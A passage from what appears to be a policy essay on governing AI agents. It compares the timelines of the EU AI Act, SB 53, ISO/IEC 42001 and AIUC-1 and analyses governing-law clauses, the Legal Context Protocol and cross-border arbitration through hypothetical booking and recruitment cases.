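One objection to this approach is that technical bodies end up deciding political questions. Hadfield and Clark raise it themselves against the EU's use of standards bodies. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute issued safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Those standards didn't need a vote because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. In 2021 ISO and the IEC published a report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of unfairness. But people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, and courts and legislatures normally settle such disputes.

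Licensing is meant to meet this objection by having the government set the required outcome. But the outcome is hard to specify, as Hadfield and Clark's own example shows. For the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, they suggest requiring "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to the best known attacks, and leaving an expert group to decide what that means. In hiring, a government could choose one statistical measure of bias, but Hadfield acknowledges that there are many and that they are incompatible with one another. If the government doesn't choose, the private regulators have to.

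China has set more specific requirements. A technical document under its 2023 rules for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The state made a clear choice, though not a democratic one, and Hadfield and Clark say the effect of these thresholds on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

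A private regulator also has to please the companies that pay it. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government supervisor, gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. America's aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark discuss both cases and blame weak public oversight. They argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies, and that a regulator that lost its licence would lose all its customers. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one another for cheating.

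That reply holds only if there are enough customers to support several private regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain in a field with only two or three companies. The market for the underlying models is nearly that small, while thousands of firms build and use agents, so their scheme may work better for the recruitment agency than for the companies whose models it uses.

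### Waiting for a legislature

Laws of this kind need a legislature willing to pass them and a government willing to pay for oversight. Hadfield and Clark say that their model can't supply political will. Passing a law isn't enough, either. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act suits agents badly, partly because of its reliance on industry self-regulation and the level of public resources behind it.

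Supporters can answer that one willing legislature may be enough. The EU put its data clauses into contracts around the world without any foreign parliament's consent. But it could do that because it controlled access to personal data from Europe, which foreign companies wanted and could not have unless they signed.

The AI Act controls access to the European market, which gives the Dutch agency and its Canadian provider an incentive to sign better contracts with each other. The Act does not give the private hospital in Nairobi the same incentive. The Canadian company might use the same terms in the hospital's contract to avoid drafting new ones, but no regulator would object if it removed them.

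## How long each route has taken

Comparing the speed of laws and private rules fairly means following each one through the same steps, from the start of work to enforcement.

| Rule | Work began | Final text | First users | Binding from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 (proposal) | July 2024, in force 1 August 2024 | Some companies cite it already | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not before those dates |
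| EU ban on AI tools for non-consensual intimate images | November 2025 (proposal for the amending law) | July 2026 | Everyone it covers, at once | 2 December 2026 | Possible since that day |
| EU AI Liability Directive | September 2022 (proposal) | None; abandoned in 2025 | None | Never | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Everyone it covers, at once | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general can sue since that day |
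| ISO/IEC 42001 | After its committee formed in 2017 | December 2023 | Amazon's cloud business, by November 2024 | Only through a contract or law | Repeat audits |
| ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers | Same committee | July 2025 | Certification bodies | When an accreditation body requires it | Accreditation bodies |
| AIUC-1 | In private | July 2025, then quarterly revisions | Unnamed customers at launch | Only through a contract or insurance policy | Auditors and insurers |
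| Legal Context Protocol | By spring 2026 | June 2026 (announced) | Too new to judge | When the parties to a deal use it | Courts or arbitrators |
| European harmonised standards | May 2023 (request) | One approved by July 2026, the rest in draft | None yet | Never by themselves | None by themselves |

The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Its duties for recruitment tools will start six years and seven months after the proposal, and those for AI in regulated products after seven years and three months. More than half of each period is waiting time that legislators built in or added later.

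### First texts and revisions

Private groups are clearly faster at producing a first text. McCormack and Hoffman described the lack of legal terms in agent commerce in April 2026, and the Legal Context Protocol, which attaches such terms to a deal, followed in June. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, its standard for agents, on 23 July 2025. The company already had several business customers and insurance partners but did not name them, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

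Some of this lead arises because a law's progress can be timed from its published first draft, while the underwriting company worked in private until its launch. The company also borrowed existing material. Goldman reports that AIUC-1 combines NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems with safeguards specific to agents. Parts of the Act were therefore in a private standard more than two years before its high-risk duties were due to take effect. That is fast, but legislators and public agencies had already written much of the material.

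Private rules differ in how often they are revised. The underwriting company revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which would mean about five revisions by now. A buyer who sees a certificate needs to know which quarter's version the auditor used.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001, its quality management standard, on 16 September 2026, replacing the 2015 edition. ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026) announced the American release. Kline writes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that the revision should have come out by 2022 under ISO's convention of updating standards every five years. He explains that ISO polls its member countries before a revision, and that a majority voted against major changes four times before agreeing on the fifth. Members then disliked a first draft that changed little, and they objected to a plan to sell a machine-readable version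 by subscription. Some consultants who worked on the standard feared that making it easier for AI to use would put them out of work. Kline expected the new edition in September 2025, but it came out a year later.

The EU amended the AI Act two years after adopting it. AIUC-1 is revised much faster, while ISO 9001, ISO's best-known management standard, went eleven years between revisions. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so a five-year review would fall around the end of 2028. Five years is a long time between reviews for a standard about AI.

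How long each route takes depends mostly on who has to agree. A company can rewrite its own standard without asking anyone, including the people its customers' AI agents might harm. ISO needs a majority of national bodies, much as a legislature needs a majority of its members.

### Auditors arrive later than the standard

Customers can't rely on a management-system standard until there are auditors to check companies against it, and this part of the private route has been slow. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, eleven months after the standard came out, and describes itself as the first major cloud provider to do so. The certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which companies use to build their own AI products. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a follow-up check by the certifier, with no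 findings. These audits are the closest thing to enforcement in the standard itself, and the public account of this one comes from AWS.

The AI-specific rules for auditors were not finished when Amazon got its certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, was published on 6 July 2025, according to its catalogue entry (ISO, 2025). That was almost 19 months after the main standard and about eight months after Amazon's announcement. Until then, accreditation bodies could apply the general standard for certifiers.

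BSI, a large British certification body, received accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies in November 2025, nearly two years after the standard was published. Once auditors are in place, a company that is already audited can add another audit fairly easily. The Isle of Man technology group Dynascale had a single audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). It gained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate two and a half years after that standard was published, and is thought to be the first organisation on the island to hold one.

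### How late standards delayed the law

The European harmonised standards have been slower still and have held up the statute they were meant to support. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by the end of April 2025, 15 months before the high-risk duties were due to start. They were not ready, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

The Commission's first plan had no fixed start date. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the duties would have applied after a transition period that began once standards and other technical specifications were available, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for recruitment and similar uses. Under that plan, how quickly a committee drafted the standards could have determined when the nurses gained the Act's protection. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

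The Council adopted the final text of the AI Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes its publication on 24 July as coming "at the very last minute". The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply with the original duties.

Companies could not have used the missing standards even with a few more weeks. Danish Standards listed the draft on logging as open for public comment until 20 August 2026, 18 days after the logging duty was originally due to begin. Comments on the drafts for risk management and cybersecurity closed on 30 July. After each comment period, the drafters still had to address the comments, hold a vote and publish the texts, and the Commission had to accept the texts.

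The recitals, or stated reasons, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the postponement, saying they had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. They also mention delays in national authorities, which governments appoint, and in "common specifications" and guidance. The Commission is responsible for the specifications and much of the guidance, so the standards bodies were not the only ones behind schedule. Still, Cooley calls the delay in harmonised standards the primary rationale for moving the recruitment deadline.

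The Act could have started without harmonised standards, because following them is optional. But each provider would then have had to work out what adequate logging meant and defend its answer to a regulator. Larger providers could have done this more easily than the Canadian company.

A law that depends on a private standard can start to apply only once that standard exists, unless legislators are willing to go ahead without it. Like the AI Act's standards, those for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, have been delayed, in this case by two months. Once standards are finished, they must also be cited, which has historically taken months by itself, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to that law. The amended AI Act adds to the drafting work because the Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product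 laws, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Companies that put AI in regulated products will need those standards by August 2028.

Some AI systems will also remain outside the high-risk duties after the new date of 2 December 2027. A system already on the EU market before then falls under those duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date may go on selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. If the Canadian company starts selling its agent in Europe in 2027, before that date, and leaves the design alone, the Dutch agency could use it in 2029 and the Act's logging duty would not yet apply. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring such systems into compliance.

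Makers keep replacing the models and tools inside their agents. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. If it does, most agents will soon lose the exemption, but providers will also have a reason to delay upgrades that would make their agents safer.

### Laws that moved quickly

Some legislation has moved as fast as people usually expect private rules to move. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier AI safety bill. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced, or nearly 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024.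 Vietnam moved faster between passage and effect, with its AI law starting about three months after the vote.

The EU's quickest AI rule bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It came in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, and has applied since 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed that regulation. Unlike the high-risk duties, it makes no exception for systems already on the market.

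Legislators could move quickly here partly because they left open which safety measures are adequate, and so needed no technical standard. They banned systems built for this purpose. They also banned other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The recitals list possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output, but the ban does not prescribe any of them. Regulators and courts will have to decide case by case what is adequate, so providers of general image tools can't yet be sure which measures will be enough.

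A similar approach could work for some accountability norms. A legislature could require anyone using an agent to name a responsible person within a few months, without waiting for a committee. A duty to keep logs that an investigator can use is harder to write that way, because someone has to specify what the logs must contain.

These laws also start binding everyone they cover on the same day. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. AIUC-1 has been public for 16 months and still binds only companies that choose it or whose customers or insurers insist on it. A statute that passes quickly therefore gets from first text to a general duty sooner than a private standard does.

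Legislatures have done worst on compensation, which matters most to the forty nurses. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. More than two years later, in February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. None of the private rules in the table would give the nurses either advantage in court.

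### Counting certificates

Measuring how many companies use a rule requires more than its publication date. For management-system standards, ISO has surveyed certification bodies for decades, so we can compare older standards with ISO/IEC 42001. The closest precedents are ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, first published in 2005, and ISO 37001, on preventing bribery, published in 2016.

| End of year | ISO/IEC 27001 certificates | ISO 37001 certificates |
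|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,732 | Not yet published |
| 2008 | 9,246 | Not yet published |
| 2020 | 44,486 | 2,065 |
| 2022 | 71,549 | 5,969 |
| 2023 | 47,291 | 7,894 |
| 2024 | 96,709 | 9,952 |

The early counts come from ISO (2009), and most of those for 2020 and 2022 come from later ISO surveys. Speeki's *The rise of ISO 37001* gives the anti-bribery figures for 2022 and 2023, and GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* has the latest totals.

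Chinese certification bodies did not report for 2023, which made the total number of information security certificates appear to fall by a third that year and then double in 2024. Kline found the gap when he examined the figures for ISO 9001, which also fell by about a third. China held 33,359 of the information security certificates in 2024. Without them the total is 63,350, so growth outside China was about 34%, compared with the headline figure of 104%.

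Even 34% may be too high, because the counting method also changed. For years certification bodies reported to ISO voluntarily, and ISO warned readers to consider this when drawing conclusions about trends. It did not publish the names of the participating bodies, since many of them treat client data as a trade secret, according to Harmes-Liedtke (2020), in *QI Data*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a drop in a country's count means fewer certificates or fewer bodies reporting. The 2024 figures come from CertSearch, a database that an international rule has required certification bodies to use since October 2024. If reporting became more complete, the count would rise even without new certificates. Coverage still varies by country because the German accreditation body does not enforce the requirement, as DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* explains.

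Comparing 2022 with 2024 avoids the gap in Chinese reports. Over those two years, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates grew by 35%, or roughly 16% a year. Certificates for ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, grew by 67%, or about 29% a year, from a much smaller base. China is not among the leading countries for ISO 37001, so its missing reports probably distort that series less, though the new database may account for some of the 2024 increase.

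ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, had 9,246 certificates three years after publication, while ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, took eight years to reach a similar number. ISO/IEC 27001 had a head start because it grew out of a British standard that companies already used. It also protects the customers that ask for it, who want proof that a supplier will keep their files safe. Negotiated clauses on customer data in software contracts reflect the same concern. A bribe usually harms someone outside the contract, such as a competitor or the public. Poor accountability for AI agents is similar in this respect, so ISO 37001 may be the better guide to how ISO/IEC 42001 will spread.

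Anti-bribery certificates have also spread unevenly across countries. Italy and Peru had 5,147 of the 9,952 certificates in 2024, while the United States had 29 and Canada had four. This concentration suggests that something in Italy and Peru, perhaps public purchasing rules, drives demand for the certificate more than any worldwide market does.

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by the accreditation association that took over from IAF, explains that the 2025 edition of the ISO survey is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. It counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025, two years after the standard was published. A growth rate can't be calculated from a single count, but the natural comparison is with ISO/IEC 27001, which had 7,732 certificates at about the same age.

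Companies that sell certification also provide evidence of demand. BSI (2026) announced in April that only a small number of organisations had obtained a certificate, but it was congratulating a client and had a reason to stress how rare the achievement was. It also cites a figure of 26% for people who say their organisation is taking steps to align with the standard. Aligning costs less than being audited, and a company can claim to be doing it without changing much.

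### Failures without a record

A comparison of speed can only include rules that left a record. A failed bill leaves a number, a text and usually a vote, so anyone can look up SB 1047, Canada's lapsed AI bill or the AI Liability Directive and count the months they took. The website of a failed private scheme may disappear. In the first table, every private rule except the harmonised standards was completed, while the laws include one that failed.

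Many ISO standards seem to attract little attention. ISO published 1,533 new standards in 2024, according to its *Shaping the future through standards*, and its certification survey that year covered 16. Most ISO standards are not suited to management-system certification, so their absence from the survey does not mean they failed. But even some of the 16 have hardly spread. Seven years after publication, the standard for managing business partnerships, ISO 44001, had 110 certificates worldwide, and a quality standard for the oil and gas industry had 26. People who argue for private rules tend to mention Wi-Fi and ISO 9001 instead.

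Counting failed bills can mislead in the opposite direction. Legislators introduce many bills they never expect to pass, so including them all would make legislatures look slower than they are on bills they mean to pass. A better test would follow every rule proposed in one period. The twenty-odd protocols for agent commerce that existed in March 2026 would be a good sample, alongside the AI bills introduced around the same time. In 2028 a researcher could check how many of each were still in use, how many bound anyone, and how many included a duty to keep records or pay for harm.

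## What a governing-law clause can carry across a border

Contracts can bind companies abroad quickly, but the duties they impose depend on their wording. Most international contracts contain a governing-law clause, which brings in the chosen country's contract law but usually not its AI rules. Even if that country's AI rules are strict, the contract usually doesn't require a company to keep logs or report incidents unless the parties write those duties into it.

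### Freedom to choose a law

Lawyers call the right to choose a contract's governing law "party autonomy". EU courts follow the Rome I Regulation of 2008, whose Article 3 lets the parties choose the law of any country, even one with no link to them. But if everything else about the contract is in a single country, the parties can't use a foreign law to avoid that country's compulsory rules.

Article 6 gives consumers extra protection, and Article 9 preserves overriding mandatory rules, which a country considers crucial to public interests such as its social or economic organisation. A court applies its own country's overriding rules. It may also apply those of the country where the parties must perform the contract, but only if those rules make performance unlawful.

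The EU's highest court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ingmar* (2000). A Californian manufacturer had hired a British firm as its sales agent under a contract that chose Californian law. When the contract ended, the firm claimed the compensation that EU law guarantees to sales agents. The court held that the firm was entitled to it despite the choice of Californian law, because the firm had worked in a member state.

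Many American courts follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, the American Law Institute's 1971 summary of judge-made rules. If the parties could have settled a point with a contract term, such as how long to keep records, the court applies the law they chose. It also applies the chosen law to other points, with two exceptions. The first is when the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, and the parties had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. The second is when the result would offend a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have applied without the clause. California's courts have relied on the second exception in refusing to let employers use another state's law to enforce non-compete clauses.

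The Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body, published non-binding principles for business contracts in 2015, and Paraguay based a statute on them the same year. The principles also let the parties choose a law with no connection to the deal. Unless the court's own law forbids it, the parties may even choose rules that no state enacted, provided the rules are generally accepted internationally as neutral and balanced. But two companies could hardly choose ISO/IEC 42001 as their governing law, because it has no rules about how contracts form or what a party owes for breaking one.

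### What comes with the chosen law

Under Article 12 of Rome I, the chosen law decides how to interpret the contract, what counts as performing it, what follows from a breach and how long the parties have to sue. The regulation does not cover administrative matters. If two companies in Singapore choose French law for a contract about an AI agent, French rules on good faith and damages will apply to them. But the choice gives French regulators no power over either company, and it does not subject them to the AI Act, which has its own article on whom it covers.

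Choosing a country's law may also leave out some of its protective contract rules. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 restricts disclaimers, but under section 27 its main restrictions don't apply when British law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. Two foreign companies can therefore choose English law and still use disclaimers that a court might reject if an English company used them.

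Public duties also apply regardless of the contract. Choosing New York law doesn't exempt a vendor whose agent talks to customers in France from the AI Act's requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The clause also does not decide the claims of people outside the contract. When an injured third party sues in an EU court, another regulation, Rome II, generally requires the court to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The forty nurses who lost their job offers suffered that loss in Kenya, so a Dutch court would probably apply Kenyan law to a negligence claim, whatever the Canadian provider and the Dutch agency had agreed. Kenyan law might help or hurt the nurses.

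### One booking and three contracts

Suppose a travel company in Singapore uses a booking agent from an American vendor. Their contract is governed by New York law and requires arbitration of disputes. A customer in Lyon asks the agent for two nights at a hotel in Lisbon, with a total budget of €800. The agent reads €800 as the limit per night and books a non-refundable room at €650 a night, so she pays €1,300.

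New York law governs the contract between the vendor and the travel company. If the contract is worth at least $250,000, a New York statute makes that choice enforceable even if neither company has a connection to the state. For a smaller contract, a New York court would look for a reasonable relationship to the state, such as the vendor having an office there. Arbitrators normally apply the law the parties chose. The choice probably suits the vendor, because New York courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses unless the loss came from gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing.

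The travel company's terms with its customers choose Singapore law, but if the customer sues in France, Article 6 of Rome I lets her keep the compulsory protection of French law, provided that the company directed its business at France. French-language pages and prices in euros would suggest that it did, but a website that people in France can merely open isn't enough. The French consumer code always treats a term as unfair if it removes or reduces a consumer's right to compensation when the trader breaks its obligations. The company therefore couldn't rely on a disclaimer for its agent's mistakes, and it would probably owe her the €500.

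If the company had not directed its business at France, Singapore law would govern her claim. The result may also depend on where she sues, because Rome I doesn't bind courts in Singapore. She may also find it hard to collect on a French judgment abroad.

Her protection may change even if the contract does not. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Nobody can rely on the proposal yet, but if it becomes law, the company could not use a governing-law clause to keep the older rules.

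The third contract is with the hotel, and the customer is the other party if the travel company books in her name. The hotel's terms will probably name Portuguese law. If they name no law, Portuguese law applies anyway under Rome I, because the hotel provides the service and is in Portugal. Article 6 doesn't protect the customer, since the hotel supplies its service entirely outside France. She has French protection against the travel company but not against the hotel, which can keep the €1,300 if the booking is valid. The travel company may owe her €500 under French law and recover nothing from the vendor under New York law.

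### Adding a duty to keep logs

Nothing in these three bodies of contract law, by itself, makes the vendor keep a record of what the agent did. Without one, the travel company can't tell whether the customer typed her budget unclearly or the agent misread it. The company could add the duty to its contract with the vendor in any of three ways:

- **Write it out.** "The vendor shall record every instruction, search, price and booking, keep the records for two years and hand them over within five days of a request."
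- **Incorporate a standard by reference.** "The vendor shall apply the event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001:2023."
- **Promise to follow a named law.** "The vendor shall keep the logs that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, as if the agent were one."

Writing the duty out takes the most drafting but leaves the least to argue about. Incorporating a standard saves work and lets engineers in different countries read the same text. But the ISO/IEC control doesn't fix how long the vendor must keep the logs or who may see them, so the contract must specify both. The contract should also name the control, because the standard lets companies leave controls out, and a vendor that promised only to follow ISO/IEC 42001 might owe no logs.

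A vague reference to outside rules can fail to bring any of them into a contract. In *Shamil Bank v Beximco* (2004), the English Court of Appeal considered a contract governed by English law "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". The court held that parties can incorporate rules from outside English law only if they identify them specifically, and that this clause did not. A promise to follow "international best practice for responsible AI" could fail for the same reason.

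The words "as if the agent were one" at the end of the third clause matter most, because the AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk systems and a booking agent isn't one. A vendor that promised only to comply with the Act could keep no logs without breaking that promise. The extra phrase turns the Act's logging requirements into a contractual duty that is binding under New York law.

These clauses don't change which law governs the three contracts, but they do make a missing log a breach that the travel company can take to arbitration. The company may struggle to prove its losses, though, because nobody knows what the missing log would have shown. A better contract would specify a consequence, such as a refund of fees or a presumption that the agent made the error. Regulators in New York, Singapore and France could not fine the vendor for breaking the promise.

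The customer could not normally enforce the promise either. New York law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit that person, and commercial contracts often include a term denying that intention. But the log may still help her. If she sues in France, the judge can order the travel company to produce it. If the company offers its services to people in the EU, the GDPR also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which should include the instructions she typed. The contract therefore creates a record that a statute lets her obtain, but her contract with the hotel does not change.

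Suppose the vendor rents its model from one company and its hotel-search tool from another. The vendor's own log might record the price the agent received but not its source. The travel company could ask for a flow-down clause that covers both suppliers. But the vendor's contract with each supplier has its own governing law, perhaps Californian for the model and Irish for the search tool, and the travel company is not a party to either contract. If the search firm loses its records, the travel company has to pursue the vendor, which must then pursue the search firm. If the model company sells only on its standard terms, the vendor must ask the travel company for an exception or find another model. Flow-down clauses therefore tend to stop at the first supplier large enough to refuse them.

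### Whether the agent's booking binds anyone

All of this assumes that the booking is a valid contract, although no person at the travel company or the hotel approved it. The software can't be a party to the contract. Calling it an "agent" is also misleading, because in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can create obligations for them. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, praises an article by Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, "not the common law agent of either".

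If DeMott is right, the travel company can't treat the software like an employee who exceeded instructions, because a tool has no authority to exceed. A vendor can still be a legal agent itself, which is the theory against Workday in the American job applicants' case. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026), the law firm partner David Hoppe raises a related worry that digital wallets controlled by AI agents can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. Someone else therefore has to be responsible.

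The main international attempt to settle who that is comes from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law is a text for legislatures to copy and has no force until they do. According to the guide published with it (UNCITRAL, 2025), the Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, including systems whose behaviour isn't fully predictable.

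Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. In the Lisbon booking, that is probably the travel company, which runs the agent, though the company might argue that the customer was using the agent.

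Under Article 8, the hotel may not rely on the booking if the traveller using the agent could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A €650 room would not make the hotel suspicious, so it could keep the money. If the agent had booked forty rooms for her, the hotel might not be able to hold her to the booking.

Under Article 10, a company that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. The Model Law doesn't determine whether the vendor or the travel company should bear the €500, and the guide distinguishes automated contracting from contracts to supply automated systems. The Model Law doesn't require logs either, but it leaves in place other laws on disclosure and on the operation of AI systems.

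Some countries already had their own rules. A Portuguese decree-law of 2004 applies ordinary contract law to deals that computers make without human intervention and treats a programming error as a mistake in forming a party's intention. If the other party should have noticed the mistake, it can't oppose a challenge to the contract on that ground. The result for the Lisbon booking would probably be the same as under Article 8.

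American law is less complete. By 2021 every state except New York had enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose section 14 allows agents to form contracts with each other. New York relies on its own statute and on E-SIGN, a 2000 federal law. Under E-SIGN, a contract doesn't lose its legal force merely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". But unlike Article 7 of the Model Law, E-SIGN has no rule for deciding whose action it is.

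No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactment during 2024. In its review of 2025, UNCITRAL (2026) counted six enactments of its model laws, all of older texts, and its 1 September status table (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for automated contracting. The secretariat relies on being told about new laws, so a country may have borrowed some provisions without appearing in its records.

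States are usually slow to take up these texts. By the end of 2024, ten states had taken up UNCITRAL's 2017 model law on electronic trade documents, and 87 had taken up its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The new text also took time to write. In 2018 Czechia proposed that UNCITRAL monitor the subject, formal work began in 2021, and UNCITRAL adopted the text in 2024.

Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier UNCITRAL texts did not deal adequately with AI's autonomy and that differences between national laws obstruct trade. A newer Commonwealth model law may speed up adoption. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it aims to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts, including this one, and is drafted as an ordinary statute. Singapore and Kenya are both Commonwealth members.

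In November 2026, Russia's economy ministry proposed rules for deals made by AI agents, to be tested first under an experimental legal regime, according to Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026). PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a new type of company designed for AI agents. If the hotel contracted with such a company, it would want to know how much money the company had.

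### Terms that an agent can find

Even where the law makes an agent's contract binding, the parties may later disagree about its terms. The Legal Context Protocol, launched on 24 June 2026, gives sellers a standard way to publish their terms. A seller puts a file called legal-context.json in a fixed place on its website, where any agent can look for it. The file links to the seller's terms and can include a hash of the text, the method for settling disputes and the jurisdiction.

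A hash is a number that a computer calculates from a document. The protocol uses a common method called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 digits and letters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different result. If the Lisbon hotel used the protocol, the booking would go like this:

1. The agent reads the file and downloads the hotel's terms.
2. It calculates the hash of the terms and compares it with the hash the hotel quoted.
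3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, it pays, and the hash goes into the payment record.
4. The hotel and the travel company each keep a copy of the terms.

If the customer later claims that the room was refundable, either side can recalculate the hash from its own copy of the terms and compare it with the one in the payment record. Keeping a copy is essential, because nobody can reconstruct the terms from the hash.

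Legal Context Protocol's *Schema*, a draft from before the launch, requires only the address of the terms and makes the other entries optional. A version numbered 2.0 also requires the protocol's version number, and the name of the hash varies between drafts. The launch statement omits these details but describes the same core: terms that agents can find, a hash in the payment record, and a choice of governing law and dispute method.

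The draft's "Governing jurisdiction" entry, which gives New York as an example, is also ambiguous. It could mean the law that applies or the place where disputes are heard, and parties often choose different places for the two. If a hotel entered "Portugal", the parties might end up arguing about which it meant.

Integra Ledger, the technology company that created the protocol, looks after it with the American Arbitration Association. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM, the payments company Circle, the retailer Wayfair and several blockchain networks among the founding contributors. Anyone may use the protocol for free, and the founders plan to be able to hand it to a neutral foundation. The draft's example file names the association's own arbitration rules as the method for resolving disputes.

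The launch statement lists the contributors backing the protocol but gives no count of the sellers that use it by publishing the file. The research firm Four Pillars considers it an open question whether the protocol will survive as a standard. Use would be easy to measure because the file is public and always in the same place. A researcher could check a few thousand hotel websites in an afternoon.

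The protocol records terms without evaluating them. According to the launch statement, sellers set their own terms, and the protocol proves what the parties agreed but doesn't make it enforceable. A hotel gets a valid hash whether it allows refunds and keeps logs for two years or refuses all refunds and keeps no logs. The American Arbitration Association also acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. In the Lisbon case, the protocol would show which cancellation terms the agent had accepted, but not why the agent had misread the budget.

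The draft comes closest to covering the duty to name a responsible person, because it has an optional entry for a legal contact. It has no entries for the other three accountability duties (logs, incident reports and compensation), though sellers can add their own or cover these matters in the terms.

Buyers could use the file to demand more from sellers. In one example from the Legal Context Protocol's drafts, a buyer's policy requires a seller to offer a way of settling disputes. A large travel company could likewise tell its agents to book only with hotels whose terms include a logging duty, which would give hotels that wanted its bookings a reason to add one. A buyer could also use the file to favor sellers with no such duties.

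## Whether arbitration can enforce accountability

A promise to keep logs does little for the travel company in Singapore if the American vendor can ignore it. Under their contract, disputes go to arbitration, in which the parties appoint one or more private individuals to decide the case and agree in advance to accept the decision, called an award. Businesses that trade across borders often prefer arbitration to courts, largely because an award is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment.

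### How an award crosses a border

Awards have this advantage because of a treaty, the New York Convention of 1958. *Contracting States*, the membership list on a website about the treaty, showed 172 parties in January 2026, including Canada, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States. As LegaCarta's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* explains, courts in these countries must also honor the agreement to arbitrate. If the vendor sued in court instead, the judge would normally refer the dispute to arbitration.

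Suppose the Dutch recruitment agency and its Canadian provider agreed to arbitrate in London. The agency claims €200,000 for the forty withdrawn job offers, and the arbitrator awards €24,000, the most the contract allows. The provider doesn't pay, so the agency takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in Ontario, where the provider has a bank account. The judge doesn't hear the case again and can't refuse because the arbitrator misread the contract. The provider can stop enforcement only by proving one of five things:

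- the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the provider had no proper notice or no chance to present its case;
- the award deals with matters the parties never agreed to arbitrate;
- the appointment of the arbitrator or the procedure broke the agreement;
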